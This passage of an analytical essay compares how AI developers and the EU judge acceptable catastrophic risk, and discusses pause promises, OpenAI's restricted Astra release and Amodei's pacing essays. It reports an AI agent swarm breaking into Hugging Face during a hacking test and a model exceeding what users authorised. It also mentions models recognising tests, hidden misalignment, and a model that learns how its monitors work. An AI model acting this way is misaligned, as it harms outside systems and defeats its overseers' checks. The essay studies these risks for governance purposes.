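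Money isn't the only reason for wanting outside reviewers. Saunders thinks that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe find it difficult to think critically about how it could go wrong. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Under its present policy, though, outside reviewers publish their opinions and the company decides.

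Outside review can fail if the developer chooses the reviewers. If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful launch, and the developer needs only one approval, it can ask them in turn until one says yes. Its chance of success is 67%, the same as when five developers can each launch alone.

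## What developers and regulators use to decide

The leading AI developers publish the rules they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Most of these rules are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. None contains a social welfare function, but the companies still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, whether benefits can justify it, and who makes the final decision.

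### Promises to benefit humanity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic states its aim in terms closer to a calculation. It wants to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

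These promises could support different verdicts on the same launch. If benefiting all of humanity means every group must gain expected years of life, the highest acceptable risk in the two-group example is 25%, because the young lose above that point. If it means humanity's total expected years must rise, the limit is 36%. If humanity includes people not yet born, the launch at 30% risk probably fails unless it also makes the future much safer or better. A company could sincerely believe it was fulfilling its mission under any of these readings.

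Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects, but it doesn't set the weight of each. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so nearly everyone who would share the risk of a launch has no right to challenge it this way.

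### Four sets of rules

Of the three companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's requires a comparison of risks and benefits. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy sets no unit for measuring risks or benefits, so a reader might learn that Anthropic expects medical progress to outweigh a danger, but not how many lives it expects to save or lose, or how it weighs the old against the young.

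If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by the risks that rivals pose anyway, it must also describe the benefits of going ahead, which may include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. That ability could benefit the world, but it is convenient for the company to count because it grows with the company's success and outsiders can't easily measure it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and any plans that depend on it. If the argument from rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher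 would need. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs them before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presents this as a stronger requirement than the one it replaced. But a critic who compared the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that the safeguards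 work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said it would announce any such change, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

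Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk manageable. An internal governance body then decides whether the case is good enough. The company presents some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because it thinks they would achieve little if it adopted them alone.

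The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk for each major danger, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing. They may not go ahead with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the European Commission enforces the law behind the Code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers or order them to withdraw a model. The law covers dangers that significantly affect the European market, so it protects Europeans first, although a safeguard against extinction would protect everyone.

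In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar California law. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| | What makes a risk acceptable | Role of benefits | Effect of rivals' conduct | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
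| Anthropic | Benefits to the world justify the remaining risk | Explained in words | Can help to justify going ahead | Two executives, and sometimes the board and trust |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Part of the mission | Can loosen the requirements | Company leaders |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case shows that the risk is manageable | Part of the mission | Some safeguards depend on industry-wide adoption | An internal governance body |
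| EU Code | The risk stays within limits the company has justified | No calculation required | No stated exception | The company, under the Commission's supervision |

A 30% chance of killing everyone would presumably fail the last three tests, since nobody could call such a risk manageable or sufficiently minimised. It might pass Anthropic's test, because the company could conclude that going ahead was better for the world if a rival were about to launch something worse. Someone who maximises expected welfare would reason this way, but a company could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything.

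### Risk limits in other industries

None of the three companies states a highest acceptable probability of catastrophe. Regulators of older industries often do:

| Regulator or rule | What could happen | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British safety regulator | An industrial hazard kills a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British safety regulator | An industrial hazard kills a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
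| American nuclear regulator | A reactor's core is damaged | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Aviation regulators | A technical failure destroys an aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Dutch guideline for hazardous sites | An accident kills ten or more people nearby | 1 in 100,000 a year |

The British figures are ceilings rather than targets. Below them, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators usually don't press for more once the risk to each person is below about one in a million a year. The value of a statistical life is therefore useful for weighing costs and benefits between the two limits, but a large benefit doesn't normally justify a risk above the ceiling.

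Extinction would kill every member of the public, so the British ceiling would allow a yearly extinction risk of at most 1 in 10,000. A launch with a 30% risk would use up 3,000 years of that allowance at once. Even the 4.9% risk that Jones's model allows with a gamma of 2 would use up 490 years. Economists get higher limits partly because they assume everyone who bears the risk receives enormous benefits, while people living near a chemical plant may get nothing from it.

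The Dutch guideline is stricter about large accidents. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the acceptable probability falls a hundredfold, and an accident that kills a hundred people must have a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million. A planner who cared only about expected deaths would lower the acceptable probability only tenfold. The Dutch therefore treat one accident with a hundred deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with one death each, which Fleurbaey's rule would not. If we extended their formula to eight billion deaths, the limit would be around 10⁻²³ a year, but nobody designed the formula for that purpose, and nobody could show that an AI system met the limit.

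### Proposals for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers should adopt similar limits. It distinguishes a risk threshold, the level above which risk is too high, from a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model is considered too dangerous without safeguards. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime.

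Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds, because people care about harm and not about test scores. But risk thresholds are harder to apply reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level, because a company isn't the right body to decide how much danger the public should accept.

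A regulator might decide that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. If 1,000 groups would attempt such an attack each year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the model could raise each group's chance by at most about a tenth. The developer could look for a laboratory task that predicts success in an attack, and require safeguards if the model helps beginners perform much better on that task.

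But the number of groups is a guess. The model is allowed to raise each group's chance by only 1% if there are 10,000 groups, but to double it if there are 100. An error in the number of groups therefore changes the capability threshold as much as an error about the model does. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses matter most and lets outsiders challenge them.

In 2025, Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that developers calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI system before they build it, as physicists did for the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no theory of what a trained model will do that is comparable to the theory of nuclear reactions the physicists used.

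### How precisely anyone can estimate the risk

If a system has passed n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. It is practical to test that many times whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions, but nobody can launch a superintelligence 30,000 times. The tests must also resemble real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

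Aircraft manufacturers can't test directly for a one-in-a-billion failure. They measure how often each part fails and multiply the probabilities for parts that would have to fail together. An AI developer could do the same with layers of safeguards. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single cause defeats all three, such as a model that has learned how its monitors work. The combined risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and the individual safeguards' failure rates barely affect it.

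Expert judgment doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and its sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these are roughly 1 in 350 and 1 in 60,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the risk would exceed the British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year on the worried group's estimate but not on the sceptics'. Both estimates are above one in a million a year.

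Anthropic mostly describes risk in words rather than numbers. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that severe hidden misalignment, meaning that a model consistently pursues harmful goals without anyone noticing, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It adds that if a model did have this fault, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% would put the risk from this source at 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1%, and keeps the 60%, would put it at 0.04%. Anthropic also has other reasons for thinking the risk is low, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, but the two readers' estimates would still differ by a factor of fifty. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, questioned the report's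 methods but agreed that the risk was low.

Capability thresholds are not precise either. Anthropic counts a model as able to automate AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize". When it released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Under a numerical risk limit, the company would still have to make such judgments, but it would also have to state how much doubt it was willing to accept.

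### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said the old approach had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

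Anthropic had also expected that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it couldn't tell whether its models had reached that level. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

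The highest levels of protection also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which says that defending a model against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have redefined the highest safeguards to make them easy to meet, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

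These reasons explain why the company expected to break its promise if it carried on. They don't show that carrying on is better for the world, because under the old policy the company would have to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The case for carrying on therefore depends on the argument from rivals. Anthropic makes a claim about welfare when it says the world could be less safe if it paused alone, but it didn't estimate how much less safe, or how likely rivals were to carry on regardless. Without those estimates, outsiders can't check the welfare comparison behind the decision.

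Anthropic replaced the promise with public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to GovAI, the company says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it but does not treat them as hard commitments. Such goals can still produce results. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters almost three months ahead of its deadline. But a company can meet every goal for its safety work and still release a model whose risks are too high.

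In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom was never in doubt, and it doesn't oblige the company to pause when the evidence is bad. The policy still seems to have some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, just before the company went public. The article doesn't make clear what this required Anthropic to do.

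### OpenAI restricts one model and shelves another

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had no proof that Astra could do this, but it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. Häggström and Saunders recommend the same approach, although the danger in this case was much smaller than extinction.

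Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a further reason for caution in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The incident showed that a model could harm outsiders before its release, so safeguards on the final product weren't enough. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also began to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

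OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities. The two-group example leaves out this option. A developer can often give the public most of a model's benefits without its most dangerous abilities, and can let people who defend computer networks use those abilities before attackers get them.

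A planner who maximised welfare might well have chosen the same restrictions. But the reasons OpenAI gave in August concerned thresholds and safeguards, and under its framework the decision depended on whether the remaining danger was small enough. The framework would have required the same safeguards whether the public version saved a million lives through better medicine or only wrote better advertisements.

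Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Restricting access does less to fix this problem, since a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even when its user is trustworthy.

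The decision fits a rule against releasing models that developers can't control. It also fits a welfare calculation, because customers could still use the earlier Astra and lost only the new version's improvements. Self-interest fits too, since another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very expensive for OpenAI. An outsider can't tell from this case which reason was decisive. A model with large benefits and a risk slightly above OpenAI's limit would reveal more, because the rule and the calculation would conflict.

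OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's approach as "defense in depth". OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. A disaster would therefore require several failures, but the combined risk still depends on whether one cause could defeat all the layers.

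### Amodei on slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the most explicit statement by a developer of the trade-off between early benefits and later safety. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He knows the harm that delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up.

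Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, summarises Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

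In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the probability depends on how carefully people build it, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. This is a fair criticism of the two-group example, in which the 30% never changes, but it applies less to Bostrom's timing model, where safety work steadily reduces the risk. A developer that has made all the right choices must still decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what probability would convince him.

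He opposes a complete halt because he considers it infeasible, doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and thinks the benefits are too great to give up. Instead he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. After training a new model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, alongside its delay of at least six weeks in training its next flagship model.

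A rough calculation shows how much these delays would have to lower the probability of catastrophe to be worthwhile for people now alive. About 7.1 million people die in six weeks. Suppose a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them, and the delay postponed it by the full six weeks. About 0.09% of the world's population would then lose their chance of a much longer life. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by a little less than 0.09 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.92%. For a 90-day delay, a reduction of less than 0.2 points would be enough.

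These reductions are small compared with the risks Amodei has mentioned. In September 2025 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. If he meant a catastrophe that kills everyone, removing a hundredth of that risk would justify a delay of about five months. If safety work reduced the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's timing model would be about 3 years using his death rate and about 13 years using the actual death rate. So if Amodei's estimate is right and delay improves safety, a person-affecting view supports waiting much longer than Anthropic has.

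Amodei could answer that no single company can choose the date for the whole world. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, says he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also says that Google had released four new models since mid-October, and that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. If Google simply takes the lead, Anthropic's delay may not postpone the benefits or the danger.

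The private cost of the delay may have been modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors considered the delay very costly.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Either delay could be shorter in practice, because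 researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

Amodei also defends Anthropic's existence by arguing that AI would be less safe without the company, because its good practices spread to competitors. His main evidence is that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies become interested in that practice. He concedes that Anthropic also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could spread good practices from second place. Settling this disagreement would require estimating how much Anthropic has accelerated AI and how much safer it has made other companies' models, and Amodei gives no figure for either.
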